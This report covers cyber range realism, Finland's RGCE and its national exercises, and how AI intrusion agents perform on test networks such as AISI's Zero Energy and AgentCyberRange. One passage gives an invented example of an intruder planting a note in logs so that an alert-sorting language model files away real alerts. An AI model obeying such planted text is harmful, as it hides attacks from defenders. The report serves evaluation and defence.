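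Next they simulated 14 users with the Human Plugin, from the American research organisation MITRE, on its default settings. Three neural networks, each trained on one term's data, scored each day's activity from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as probably human. Their average scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.31, partly because the simulated users exchanged very little data.

Lamp and colleagues then made each simulated user stop for an hour after a random number of tasks, as if for a meeting. All three neural networks scored the new version higher.

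The type of machine may explain some of the low scores. The simulated users ran on virtual machines in a server cluster, and the neural networks had learned to treat virtual machines and servers as non-human. But behaviour mattered too, because the idle hour raised the scores on the same type of machine. The result does not directly apply to HTTPBot or GHOSTS, but HTTPBot follows link after link, so it might also score badly unless an operator schedules breaks for it.

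The same task might be harder for an AI agent than for the neural networks. The networks were trained on months of labelled recordings of the whole network's traffic, while an intruder often sees only the traffic of the machine it has compromised. The agent could instead examine the files and programs on that machine, which Lamp and colleagues did not test.

### Scripts and language models

Many simulated users still follow a script. The simulated users in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* exchange emails and open files on a fixed schedule. A simulated administrator also occasionally connects to other machines and runs commands. This is useful because intruders often move around a network with the same tools, and a defender who treats every remote command as an attack will raise false alarms.

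Newer systems make the scripts less predictable. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) describes Droids, a program that randomly varies what its simulated users do and when. Droids builds ordinary users and slow, stealthy attackers from the same components, which should make it harder to detect attackers just by recognising the software. In *ACTING* (2026), trainers can change the simulated users' behaviour during an exercise, and some users have better IT skills than others.

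*GHOSTS SHADOWS*, an add-on that CMU SEI has since replaced, went further by letting a language model decide what simulated employees did next and write their documents, chat messages and social media posts. CMU SEI's *GHOSTS NPC Framework* describes the current version, in which simulated employees also have social connections and beliefs that change with experience. This version still has a light option that produces traffic without opening real programs, so one computer can run hundreds of users. An organiser with limited hardware has to choose between simulating a few employees in detail and simulating many with less detail.

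Language models can introduce artefacts of their own. In *Measuring the Effect of Induced Persona on Agenda Creation in Language-based Agents*, Newsham, Hyland and Prince (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo plan the working days of simulated employees, intended as decoys for attackers. At first, tasks tended to appear in the schedule in the order the researchers had listed them. Nearly every activity also took about an hour, including coffee breaks, which averaged 56 minutes. After the researchers added a general instruction to the model, the average coffee break fell to 31 minutes. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now very old, and a current model would probably plan a more believable day, but somebody would still need to check the schedules.

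*Chimera* (2025) used language models to simulate whole workforces at a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution. Some simulated employees were malicious, and the resulting logs can help researchers develop software that detects insiders who steal or sabotage. Real companies rarely share such logs because they are sensitive.

The behavior of these livelier users is hard to repeat, which is a drawback in tests of AI intrusion agents. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) notes that GHOSTS does not produce the same outcome every time when generative AI controls its users. Suppose researchers test two agents on the same hospital network. In the first run, a simulated nurse happens to email a password to a colleague and the agent finds it. In the second run, no one sends the email and the other agent fails. The researchers would need many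 runs to tell whether the first agent was more skilled or just luckier, or they could go back to a script so that the nurse does the same things in both runs.

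## The national exercises held on RGCE

Finland's national cyber security exercises, known as KYHA, are the main documented use of RGCE. In each one, staff from organisations such as government agencies, hospitals and transport companies spend a week defending emulated systems against a red team. JYVSECTEC has run the exercises since 2013 with support from the Ministry of Transport and Communications, according to Jamk's *Ministers from different sectors visited the national cyber exercise in Jyväskylä* (2026).

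### Four exercises a year

The ministry and Jamk have a cooperation document, and one of its aims is to promote annual exercises. JYVSECTEC plans the exercises and carries them out, while the Security Committee, a government body for preparedness, has a guiding role. Rauli Paananen, the ministry's national cyber security director, and Tero Kokkonen, who directs Jamk's Institute of Information Technology, have led several of the weeks together. (Kokkonen was also the lead author of the 2015 paper on RGCE's traffic generator.)

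Little is public about the earliest exercises. The Finnish Defence Forces may have had a larger role in them, since Kokkonen and colleagues wrote in 2015 of national exercises that the Defence Forces organised. Jamk's *Healthcare cyber readiness improved in a national cyber exercise* (2022) describes the first exercise for healthcare organisations, held in November 2022. By 2023 JYVSECTEC was holding four exercises a year. Recent exercises for municipalities and critical infrastructure have taken place in February, those for state administration in May, those for security authorities in September and those for healthcare in November.

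The police, the National Cyber Security Centre and Valtori, which provides IT services to most central government agencies, took part in both the first healthcare exercise and the state administration exercise the following year. A hospital under attack would need to call the police and the centre in real life too. Private companies also take part. Anders Adlercreutz, the education minister, said on a visit in February 2026 that it was rare worldwide for public and private organisations to train together like this.

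The security authorities' exercise in September 2023 had more than 200 participants from nearly 20 organisations, including the police, the Defence Forces, the Border Guard and Customs. Jamk's *National cyber exercise tests the skills of security authorities* (2023) calls it the largest in history, which presumably means the largest in KYHA's history. More than 120 officials attended the state administration exercise in May 2025, and almost 200 people from eight organisations took part in an exercise that September.

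By November 2025 the exercises had involved more than 3,200 people and more than 80 organisations, according to Jamk. That is an average of about 250 people a year since 2013. Two of the four exercises in 2025, held in May and September, had about 320 people in total, so KYHA has probably grown a good deal. Jamk did not say whether it counted repeat participants once or each time they attended.

The exercises also help explain RGCE's scale. Since 2011 Jamk has done nearly €25 million worth of work to develop the expertise and technical environment that cyber exercises need, Kokkonen said in Jamk's *Cyber attacks may call for government-level decision-making* (2025).

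### A week with a failing login service

The state administration exercise of 29 May to 2 June 2023 is a useful example because Jamk named some of the targets. Jamk's *National cyber exercise targeted online services familiar to citizens* (2023) lists Suomi.fi identification, which many government websites use to check who a user is. The participants included the Digital and Population Data Services Agency, which is responsible for that service, the Tax Administration, the Legal Register Centre and the National Land Survey. Jamk did not publish a day-by-day account, but its descriptions of other exercises fill in most of the steps.

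Planning starts with the scenario. Karjalainen wrote that the scenario determines what participants are supposed to learn, and that organisers have to set it at the right level because people without basic knowledge may not notice some of the events. Jamk then adapts RGCE to the plan. For an exercise about Suomi.fi, the range would need an emulated login service and several agencies' systems that depend on it, so that a failure of the service could spread to them.

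Participants also need an introduction to the range. Karjalainen warned that the emulated workplace is unlikely to match the real one exactly, and that people who aren't prepared for this may spend much of the exercise thinking about how the tools differ.

The red team then begins its attacks. The organisers divide the scenario into events, each aimed at some part of the emulated network. A "green team" may look after the range itself, so that nobody mistakes a real fault for a planned one. In 2023 the attacks affected the login service and systems with data on properties and apartments.

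A shared login service is an attractive target because one successful attack can slow or stop the services of several agencies. Such an attack is also confusing to investigate. Staff at the Land Survey might see only that customers could no longer log in to look up their apartments. They would have to work out whether their own system had failed, and the evidence might be in another agency's logs.

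Jamk's online course page *What is a cyber exercise* describes how participants handle the technical side of such an investigation by tracing a multi-stage attack through different organisations' systems, then building a timeline and a map of the attacker's activity. For the Suomi.fi attack, the timeline might show that the intruder was in the login service for two days before any organisation's customers noticed.

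The blue teams have to tell other people what they find. The National Land Survey of Finland says it practises communication, managing the situation, and cooperation between its units and with other authorities, as well as technical investigation. In the 2025 state administration exercise, Valtori held regular meetings with other authorities to share information and decide what to do. That exercise also used crisis communication guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre had published earlier that year.

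Organisers can steer the incident as it happens. Paananen explained that they can escalate a situation until a single authority is no longer responsible for it, and the decision may go up to the government. If the blue teams restored the login service too quickly, nobody would get to practise that step.

In the review, the organisers go through the whole scenario, including the attackers' methods and tools and how the defenders could have found traces of them. Working professionals are usually assessed as a team rather than individually, and the assessment often produces a list of things to improve. After the healthcare exercise of November 2025, the chief information officer of the wellbeing services county of Kymenlaakso (one of the regional bodies that run public healthcare) said the county had many such improvements to make.

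### Why there is no winner

Unlike many capture-the-flag events, KYHA does not rank participants by the challenges they solve. Mari-Leena Talvitie, the science minister, said after the February 2026 visit that the exercises were about preparing for threats and did not involve competition.

The blue teams do not compete, mainly because they need each other's information. In the September 2023 scenario, a state attacker tried to reach the police, the Defence Forces and the Border Guard by several routes. Paananen said the participants could overcome the attack only by combining what they knew. For example, the police might find an unfamiliar program on a server when the Border Guard has already worked out what it does. If the two were competing, the Border Guard would gain by keeping quiet, and the exercise should prevent that habit.

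Rankings would also be unfair. One organisation may face a harder attack than another, or bring less experienced staff because they have the most to learn. Valtori's security chief said part of the benefit was bringing in new people and giving participants new roles. An organisation trying to win would be more likely to send the same experts every year.

### Ports, suppliers and AI in 2026

The exercise of 9–13 February 2026 focused on logistics. Jamk invited municipal organisations from the south-eastern coastal region of Kymenlaakso, logistics operators, and the organisations responsible for national traffic management and weather services. According to Jamk, the attackers mainly targeted land and sea transport and port operations. Kokkonen said that Finland is logistically an island, which is a good reason to practise for a port shutdown.

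The state administration exercise of 25–29 May dealt with supply chains and critical dependencies. According to Jamk, the attackers used the tactics of real groups to try to disrupt services for citizens. The focus on dependencies continues from 2023, when agencies discovered how much they relied on one login service. A supplier's software can create the same kind of dependence, and the agency using it may know even less about what has gone wrong.

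The security authorities' national exercise of 21–25 September was the first in which AI was "targeted", according to Jamk's headline. This means AI systems were among the victims, but the headline does not show whether the red team also used AI to attack. It would not be surprising if it did, though this is only a guess. Kokkonen had said in 2023 that the exercises always used the latest real attack techniques, and Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport and communications agency, had named the use of AI in attacks as a key concern that June.

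The same agency's cyber security centre had also warned about attacks on AI systems. Demokraatti's *Kyberuhkien taso yhä korkealla* (2026) reports the centre's explanation that attackers can mislead an AI system by giving it false or manipulated information, and so cause a data leak or weaken security controls. Suppose an agency uses a language model to sort security alerts. An intruder who can write to the log that the model reads might add a note saying that the night's strange logins are planned maintenance. If the model believes the note, it may file the alerts away before a person sees them. (This is an invented example, and the September attacks may have been quite different.)

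Defending the alert-sorting model against attack would give the authorities useful practice, but it would not test whether an AI intrusion agent could break into the agency by itself. Even if the red team used AI, the result would depend on how much of the work its human members did.

### How good is the evidence that people learn?

Participants rated KYHA's overall success 3.7 on average, on a scale of 1 to 4, in feedback from 2021 to 2024, according to Jamk. If they could give only whole numbers, roughly 70% or more must have given a 4, because the rest could have given at most a 3. Jamk did not publish how many people responded, so it is hard to know whether less satisfied participants skipped the form.

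The Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Praiseworthy performance by security authorities in national cyber exercise* (2024) reports that a government cyber coordination group praised the participants in that September's exercise and concluded that their skills had kept pace with the threats. This is not an independent assessment, because Paananen, who led the group, works for the ministry that supports KYHA and has led several of the exercises himself.

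Karjalainen's dissertation describes a common way to sort such evidence, developed by the training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick. It separates how participants reacted, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and what results followed. KYHA's 3.7 measures reaction. The evidence on behaviour and results is mostly Paananen's remark in 2026 that participants had reported using their experience to defend against attacks. That is encouraging, but examples or a comparison of organisations that had and hadn't taken part would make it much stronger.

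Jamk's studies of learning concern student exercises on RGCE, which are separate from KYHA. To design the questionnaire, five experts chose from 630 areas of knowledge in a NIST framework. The researchers kept the areas that at least four experts had chosen and merged those that overlapped. This left 44 topics, although "hacking methodologies" and "cybersecurity and privacy principles" each appear twice on the list.

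The students answered five questions about each topic. Three were about whether the topic came up in the exercise, whether they personally encountered it, and whether their knowledge of it increased. The other two were the before-and-after ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10. The form had 220 questions, which is probably why fewer than half of the students who started it in 2019 finished it.

In 2019 the students received the questionnaire only after the exercise, so they had to rate their earlier knowledge from memory. This has an advantage, because beginners often don't realise how little they know until they have tried something. But it also makes the improvement easy to exaggerate. Students who have just worked hard for a week will probably want to feel that it was worth it, and can lower their "before" scores accordingly.

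The 2020 study, of an exercise the pandemic forced online, is better because the questionnaire was part of the course and all 33 students answered it. The students reported statistically significant gains on 43 of the 44 topics. Chance alone would produce about two such results at the usual 5% threshold, so it can't explain 43. But a general feeling of having learned a lot could have led students to rate themselves higher on every topic.

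The one topic without a gain, analysing individual packets with suitable tools, is some evidence against that explanation. Only one of the teams had used a tool that could do this, so the students apparently distinguished between what they had practised and what they hadn't. Still, a practical test before and after the exercise, such as finding an intrusion in a set of logs, would have been more convincing.

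Karjalainen acknowledged that the samples were small and that researchers who design their own questionnaires may introduce bias. Interviews with three members of the teaching staff showed that staff found it hard to follow what each student was doing online, so they simplified the grading and assessed whole teams. Karjalainen recommended a tool that would collect statistics on individual students.

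Flagship 1 took place online on 12–13 January 2021 as part of CyberSec4Europe, a European research project, and was open to the project's partners, according to Jamk (2020). The 36 participants came from 22 organisations and did not need a technical background or previous experience of exercises. They joined the investigation teams of a fictional organisation, and each team worked out for itself what an attacker had done and how to respond.

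Afterwards, the participants said they had learned new tools and processes, and why a team needs to communicate well internally and with outsiders. Jamk's account is based on their feedback and the organisers' observations. It is quite believable, but beginners would probably learn new tools in any competent practical exercise.

### Ratings of an exercise and the realism of its network

None of this evidence shows how realistic RGCE is. A participant may give KYHA a 4 because the scenario was interesting, the organisers were helpful, or they met the person they would have to phone in a crisis. A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary attack without using a network, can offer all of these.

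High ratings are some evidence of realism, because an agency's staff would probably notice and complain if RGCE's version of their systems were clearly unrealistic. But staff can judge only what they see, and an official working on a press statement, for example, has no reason to check whether the simulated users browse like people.

The learning studies have a similar limitation because every student in them used RGCE. Karjalainen thought realistic scenarios probably made it easier for students to use their new skills at work. Testing this would require a second group that did the same exercise on a plainer network, ideally with a follow-up some months later. If both groups learned equally well, the emulated internet and simulated users would have added little for those students, however accurate they were.

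### Why the red team does not get a score

The KYHA exercises have run for years, but they are a poor source of data on how well attackers do on RGCE, against which an AI agent could be measured, because the red team's job is to give the defenders something worth investigating. If an attack failed early, the defenders would have little to investigate for the rest of the week. Organisers can prevent this by planting flaws or telling the red team where to look, but a break-in is then weak evidence of the attackers' ability.

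The organisers' steering also distorts the red team's behaviour. For example, the red team might take over a login service on Tuesday but wait until Thursday to shut it down, because the organisers want the agencies to practise crisis communication that day. The two-day delay would reflect the lesson plan rather than the attackers' speed. A red team may also leave clearer traces than a real intruder would, so that less experienced defenders have a chance of finding them.

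Results from different years would be hard to compare even without these interventions. JYVSECTEC updates the attacks every year and adapts the environment to the participants, so the red team attacked police systems in September 2023 and port systems in February 2026. The defenders change too. If one red team took longer to break in than another, the reason could be a harder network, better defenders or weaker attackers.

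An AI agent could take the red team's place, but the organisers would have to change the rules by giving it a fixed goal and starting point, no longer helping it, and recording how long it took and how many attempts it made. They would also need to repeat the attack. Matching the 12 runs in AISI's Zero Energy test would take 12 exercise weeks with 120 officials each, which is 1,440 weeks of staff time, or roughly 30 years of work for one person. After the first week, the officials would also know what was coming.

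A smaller study during an ordinary exercise would be more practical. Karjalainen mentions that some exercises have a "purple team", which watches the other teams for research. Such a team could follow an AI agent through one part of the network and note which machines it searched, whether it read the simulated staff's email and what it did when a defender locked its account. These notes could show which parts of the surroundings the agent used and which it ignored, though they would not give it a score.

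## Who can use RGCE, and on what terms

An organisation that tests what AI models can do, such as AISI, would have to make an arrangement with Jamk before running an agent on RGCE. Outsiders have gained access to the range in several ways. Organisations buy exercises and training, researchers use the range through contracts or joint projects, the Finnish state pays for exercises in critical sectors, and the European Union funds work with foreign partners. A Canadian college also acquired a copy. Jamk's staff run the environment in every case except, presumably, the Canadian copy.

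### Buying an exercise or a research service

The simplest way to use RGCE is to buy an exercise or a training course, for which JYVSECTEC prepares the scenario and operates the range. ECSO lists RGCE among "commercial off the shelf" ranges in its guide for buyers, but the same entry also includes tailored environments for one organisation's training, exercises or research. A port can therefore ask for an exercise in which its own booking system fails, though a new environment will presumably cost more than an existing one.

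Individuals can also enrol at Jamk, whose students have taken part in exercises on RGCE. Its master's degree in cyber security has a listed tuition fee of €12,000 for students from outside the European Economic Area. Jamk also offers separate cyber security courses through its open university.

Research is a less standardised service. In its profile on b2match, a website where organisations look for project partners, JAMK University of Applied Sciences offers research and development that uses RGCE. The profile also mentions a cooperation agreement with Finland's Ministry of Defence. A company could pay for the research directly, or a grant could cover it.

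One recent offer came fairly close to what an AI evaluator might want. In b2match's *A possible project partner?* (2025), a Jamk specialist sought partners to bid for European funding for AI in manufacturing, and offered RGCE and Jamk's computing cluster for modelling realistic events and for training and testing machine learning models. In a manufacturing project, these models would more likely detect faults or intrusions than carry out intrusions themselves. Still, Jamk clearly regards the range as a place to test AI. It also seems to want more foreign partners, since the Ministry of Education and Culture is funding a Jamk project from 2026 to 2028 to develop its cyber security research internationally.

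### State funding for critical sectors

A small waterworks could hardly afford an emulated water network for one exercise, but public funding spreads the cost across a sector. Jamk received €1.4 million for the food supply chain, according to its *A cyberattack targeted at food production value chain can have serious consequences* (2021). It then began a larger programme with the National Emergency Supply Agency.

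That programme ran from August 2022 to June 2026 and covered logistics, water and finance. The agency and Jamk paid for it jointly, and Jamk did the development work. Jamk (2022) described a steering group that also included the national cyber security centre and the Ministry of Transport and Communications. Companies and authorities in each sector got an environment modelled on the systems they use and a pilot exercise to try it out. According to Jamk, the water sector's exercise in December 2025 lasted three days, which is shorter than a KYHA week.

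More than 300 people took part in the three pilots. The National Emergency Supply Agency reported that 217 of them answered the feedback surveys and gave the exercises 3.8 out of 4 for developing their organisation's competence. All 217 wanted their organisation to take part in similar exercises again, though this doesn't show that their organisations would pay to do so. The agency presented the expanded range as a basis for continuous training but did not explain who would pay for exercises after June 2026.

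A similar project for manufacturing runs from January 2026 to December 2028, again with money from the agency and Jamk. Jamk's *Valmistavan teollisuuden resilienssi* sets out the steps:

1. Jamk maps the participating companies' operations and supply chains.
2. It identifies the threats that could stop production.
3. It draws up shared requirements for the environment, based on what the companies report.
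4. It builds the environment, and the companies try it in a pilot exercise.

The companies supply information about their processes and technical systems, so they influence what Jamk builds. The National Emergency Supply Agency (Huoltovarmuuskeskus) said the new environment would centre on operational technology. It also wants production staff, IT staff and managers to practise agreeing on what has happened and what to do next.

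### A copy in Canada

Fanshawe College, in London, Ontario, chose Jamk in 2022 to supply a replica of RGCE. The college's dean first met people from Jamk at an education conference, according to *Fanshawe enters partnership to improve cybersecurity education*, an article in the student newspaper Interrobang. The college announced that JYVSECTEC would build the replica on its London campus and tailor it to the college's needs, so "replica" may be too strong a word. Neither side has published the copy's size.

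Besides providing the software, Jamk agreed to share knowledge with Fanshawe's specialists and teachers, and the college joined the CyberRange Hub, a network of users who can share environments. The Finnish side had already modelled healthcare, the food chain and transport, and Fanshawe's associate dean, Dev Sainani, said the college could build and contribute others. Fanshawe acquired the range for its own teaching and research, so it probably operates its copy itself. Neither side announced a price.

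The project produced a working range, or at least one that was ready to show. Fanshawe College announced it on 28 February 2024, about 15 months after Jamk announced the agreement. The college said the range was in its School of Information Technology and was for students to get practical experience. It does not appear to have published how many students use the range, whether it has added any environments, or whether anyone has done research there.

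Buying a copy would suit an AI evaluator with a large budget. The owner could run tests for weeks without making room for exercises, and could change the network without asking anyone. A second site is also useful for checking results. If the Canadian range contained the same emulated hospital as the Finnish one, researchers could run an agent in both and check whether a success depended on a quirk of one installation.

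### CITADEL Range

The European Defence Fund is putting €60 million into CITADEL Range, a project to develop cyber ranges for Europe's armed forces. Jamk is the only Finnish participant, alongside 38 other organisations (Jamk, 2025). The average share is about €1.5 million, but the shares are probably very unequal, and Jamk has not published its own. The Estonian foundation CR14 coordinates the project, according to Nortal, a technology company that is also taking part.

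The project lasts 42 months. Masaryk University's *CITADEL Range* gives the dates as November 2025 to April 2029, while Cylab's *CITADEL Range* puts both a month later. RGCE is one of the environments that the partners can use and develop, but the project does not turn it into a shared European range. In 2017 the European Defence Agency began an earlier project to pool existing ranges instead of building a new one, and Finland was one of eight countries taking part by 2021, according to EDA (2021).

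CITADEL Range includes work on AI, and Marko Vatanen, who is responsible for RGCE, expects the project to bring AI into the range more broadly. CybExer (2026), the cyber range company leading that work, describes AI-driven scenarios and tools for training. Belgium's Royal Military Academy says AI should help create more realistic environments with less time, money and staff. The public plans are mostly about using AI to build and run exercises, and do not include measuring how well an AI agent can break in.

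AI evaluators might still benefit from the project, because the partners plan a common language for describing what a range should contain. If it works, researchers could describe a test network once and build it on several ranges, making results from different countries easier to compare. But the project also covers classified cross-border exercises, so some of its results may never be available to civilian evaluators.

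### What it might cost

Jamk does not appear to have published a price list for RGCE. In May 2025 it reported nearly €25 million of development work, which works out at a little under €1.8 million a year since 2011, though not all of it went into the range itself. A customer would not have to pay for all that work again, but an evaluator building something comparable from scratch would probably need years.

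CybExer's prices give a better idea of what customers pay in this market. In 2024 the company submitted a price document to the British government's digital marketplace that includes what it calls an "AI research & testing platform". The table shows the platform and some related services.

| CybExer service | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and testing platform, licence for one year | £85,000 | £2,100,000 |
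| The same platform as an online service, one year | £64,000 | £340,000 |
| Support and maintenance for an online service, one year | £80,000 | £220,000 |
| Red team exercise or training, one event | £40,000 | £270,000 |
| Live-fire exercise or training, one event | £40,000 | £750,000 |

Support costs extra, as does hosting on another company's servers. A year of the online AI platform with support would therefore cost between £144,000 and £560,000, excluding such hosting. The highest licence price is about 25 times the lowest, so the price evidently depends heavily on the size of the environment and the amount of tailoring.

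These prices indicate only the order of magnitude of the cost. CybExer is a different company with a different product. Jamk might charge a research partner much less because it is a university, or more if it had to build a network specially. Either way, the evaluator would also have to pay for the AI model and its own staff.

### What a test of an AI agent would need

Repeated attempts without help from the organisers make technical demands that a one-off exercise does not. The organisers have to restore every machine to the same saved state between runs, because an agent changes the network as it works. It might change a password, delete a log or leave a program on a server so that it can return, and without a reset the next run would begin on a network that had already been broken into. Of these technical demands, identical resets are the hardest to check from public information. ECSO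 recommends that buyers ask whether a range can save scenarios, clone them and run several copies in parallel. It mentions none of these features in its entry on RGCE, though its entry on CybExer's platform mentions returning virtual machines to a saved state.

RGCE consists largely of virtual machines, so JYVSECTEC can very probably restore them, though the range's size makes this harder. RGCE had 6,000 machines in 2021, so twelve full copies would need 72,000. Copying only the hospital would require far fewer machines, but then twelve agents would share one emulated internet, and one agent might take over a website that another needed. Running the attempts one after another would avoid this but take longer, and the range is also busy with exercises. Any physical devices would need to be reset separately.

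Unattended runs look more feasible. In 2022 Jamk described RGCE as continuously operational, and its simulated users work automatically under central control, so the background activity should continue overnight without staff. The evaluator's software would also need to be able to start a run, check whether the agent had reached its goal, end the run and begin the next. According to ECSO, the French company Amossys lets customers control every part of its range from other software. Jamk may offer something similar, but it has not said so publicly.

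Public evidence is strongest for logs, since Forskning.fi confirms that researchers can capture RGCE's traffic. The evaluator would also need logs from the machines, because an agent can do a lot on one machine without sending anything across the network. They would also want a record of what the simulated users did, in case one of them gave the agent a password. It is unclear how much of this material Jamk would let an outside customer take away.

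The link to an outside model should be narrower than the remote access that people had in Jamk's online exercise in 2021. One workable design would keep the model outside and give it control of a single attack machine inside the range:

1. The model sends a command, such as an instruction to scan the neighbouring addresses.
2. A gateway at the edge of the range passes the command to the attack machine and blocks any other connection.
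3. The attack machine runs the command, and the gateway sends the output back as text.

The evaluator would also have to switch off web search and any other online tools that the model can use from its own data centre, because the gateway at RGCE could not control them. Jamk does not appear to have described such a gateway. Jamk could avoid the problem by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computing cluster and connecting the cluster only to the range. But that would exclude models available only from their developers' data centres, and the cluster may be too small for the largest open-weight models.

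Finally, the evaluator would need permission to publish. Jamk's own researchers have published work on RGCE for years, but an outside test might be more sensitive because some of the environments imitate real organisations' systems. A hospital, for example, may not want details published of how an agent got through a close copy of its network. Permission would be easier to get for a fictional organisation, like the one in the 2021 exercise. The parties should agree on what can be published before the test, because an evaluator who can publish only the successes, or only the failures, would give a misleading picture of the model.

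### RGCE's record with AI agents

No published test of an AI intrusion agent appears to have used RGCE. This is only weak evidence that nobody has run such a test there, because a company that pays for a private test has little reason to announce it, and work for the Ministry of Defence may well be secret. Researchers could also have used the range without naming it in their results.

Interest in AI is more public at other military ranges and exercises. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (2025) proposes using an American military training platform, which can connect to a training town with its own physical infrastructure. The first two features it lists for a cyber arena, realistic complexity and isolation, match the first two on Jamk's 2020 list. Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that in November 2026 NATO's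 cyber defence centre in Tallinn brought AI agents into an exercise in offensive operations. Such an exercise could give organisers experience of controlling agents on a range, but it would not necessarily measure what the agents can do without people.

RGCE's lack of a public record also means more work for the first evaluator to use it. A new agent's result is easier to judge on a range where several models have already attempted the same attack. On RGCE, the evaluator would have to run older models too, and probably some human experts, for comparison.

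## AI agents on test networks with little background activity

AISI has run a series of models against one of its own ranges, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. In late 2026 it reported results for three OpenAI models on a harder range, Zero Energy. Researchers in China have published two larger collections of test networks, AgentCyberRange and RangeFactory. None of the four appears to simulate staff at work, so an agent's result depends almost entirely on the computers and their flaws.

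### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended company network. An agent starts by exploring the network and must take over all of it to finish. AISI counts how many of the attack's 32 steps the agent completes, so an agent can show progress without finishing. SpecterOps, an American security company, says in *Cyber Ranges for AI* that AISI credits the company with helping to design and build the ranges used in AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

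In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI reported that it averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete attacks account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. That is only slightly better than Opus 4.6, which suggests that much of the gap came from a few attempts that got past some obstacle and then completed the remaining steps.

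AISI let the newest models use 100 million tokens per attempt but stopped GPT-4o, from 2024, at 10 million. The lower limit probably made little difference to GPT-4o. In an AISI chart that The Decoder reprinted, the older models' progress levels off early, while the newest models make most of their progress after the first million tokens.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's interpretation that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Two equally good models could easily differ by three successes in ten attempts, so this result alone would be weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version was also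 the first model to solve Cooling Tower, AISI's range with an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The earlier version failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking operational technology, because it got stuck in the office part of the network.

### Zero Energy

In April AISI also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, again with SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design.

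*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The company has three separate "forests" of Windows computers, for corporate, management and research systems. A forest is a self-contained system of accounts and permissions, so an administrator of one does not automatically control another. The company encrypts or signs its internal traffic, gives its administrators a dedicated workstation, and runs endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity on each computer.

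The agent started on an attack machine connected to the network, but it had no staff login. AISI told it to obtain a scrambled copy of the password for the main administrator account in the research systems and gave it no hints.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the range to last much longer.

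The models also worked differently from those on AISI's earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The lack of a planted route probably explains some of this difference, because an agent on The Last Ones could make a lot of progress by recognising familiar weaknesses.

A mistake in the router's settings made the test easier than AISI intended. The agent could make its connections look as if they came from inside the network, and so reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the agent's ability to move through a network and reach a goal than about its ability to break in.

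AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The twelve runs of about 15 hours each would have taken more than a week if run one after another, so AISI must have run several copies of the network at once.

### AgentCyberRange and its idle machines

Other researchers can't download The Last Ones to check AISI's results. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai published an open alternative, *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, which has two parts. In the web part, agents look for 110 flaws in 15 real applications, including the blogging software WordPress. Of these, 18 were previously undisclosed, 56 were publicly known, and the researchers added the other 36. In the network part, agents are given one address and have to spread as far as they can through a network like a company's.

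There are eight such networks, with 15 to 23 machines each. Only 43 of the 156 machines lie on a planned attack route, and the other 113 mainly give the agent more to search. The networks contain business software such as wikis and code repositories, and some have protective software, traps or an AI model acting as a defender.

Six senior security experts helped with the construction. For each test attempt, a program called CAGE sets up a fresh network, runs the agent, and checks each machine for evidence that the agent took control of it, so an agent gets no credit for merely claiming success.

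GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, did best. On average over three attempts, it completed 31.7% of the network tasks and found 16.1% of the web flaws. With detailed hints, such as the names of known flaws, these scores rose to 46.3% and 33.0%.

The tests had different goals and limits, which may partly explain why these results seem poor for a model that had completed The Last Ones. Liu and colleagues wanted the agent to take over every machine it could, and they stopped it after 500 steps or two hours. AISI let agents work towards one final goal for up to 100 million tokens. The median successful attempt on Zero Energy took more than seven times as long as Liu and colleagues allowed, so their limits may have cut off some attacks that would have worked.

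Their analysis of the failures is directly relevant to background realism. Agents spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, while an experienced human attacker would have chosen more promising ones. They also overlooked useful information. In one network, agents took over the company's wiki but missed a login that led to the next machine because they did not search the wiki systematically.

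Simulated staff who write documents may create openings that some agents never use. The strongest models of December 2026 may well read such documents more carefully than those of June.

### RangeFactory and the effect of a bigger network

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, automated most of the work of building test networks. Their system uses AI agents to do it in three stages:

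1. An agent attacks known flaws one at a time, and records what access each attack needs and what access it provides. This worked for 239 of 257 flaws.
2. The system joins three compatible attacks into a route through a company-like network. It rejects a route if, for example, the first attack only lets the intruder read files but the second requires the intruder to run commands.
3. Another agent, with instructions for each separate attack, tries the whole route. The system keeps the network only if this agent succeeds.

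Setting up a candidate network and trying the attack once took about 16 minutes on average. Of 1,840 candidates, 1,148 passed. They contain 287 different attack routes, and each route appears in four networks of different sizes.

This method could favour attacks that suit AI agents, because an agent has already completed each one with help. Jiang and colleagues had a stronger model retry 150 of the rejected networks to see how many good ones the system had discarded, and it succeeded on 12. They don't claim that the networks they kept are an unbiased sample.

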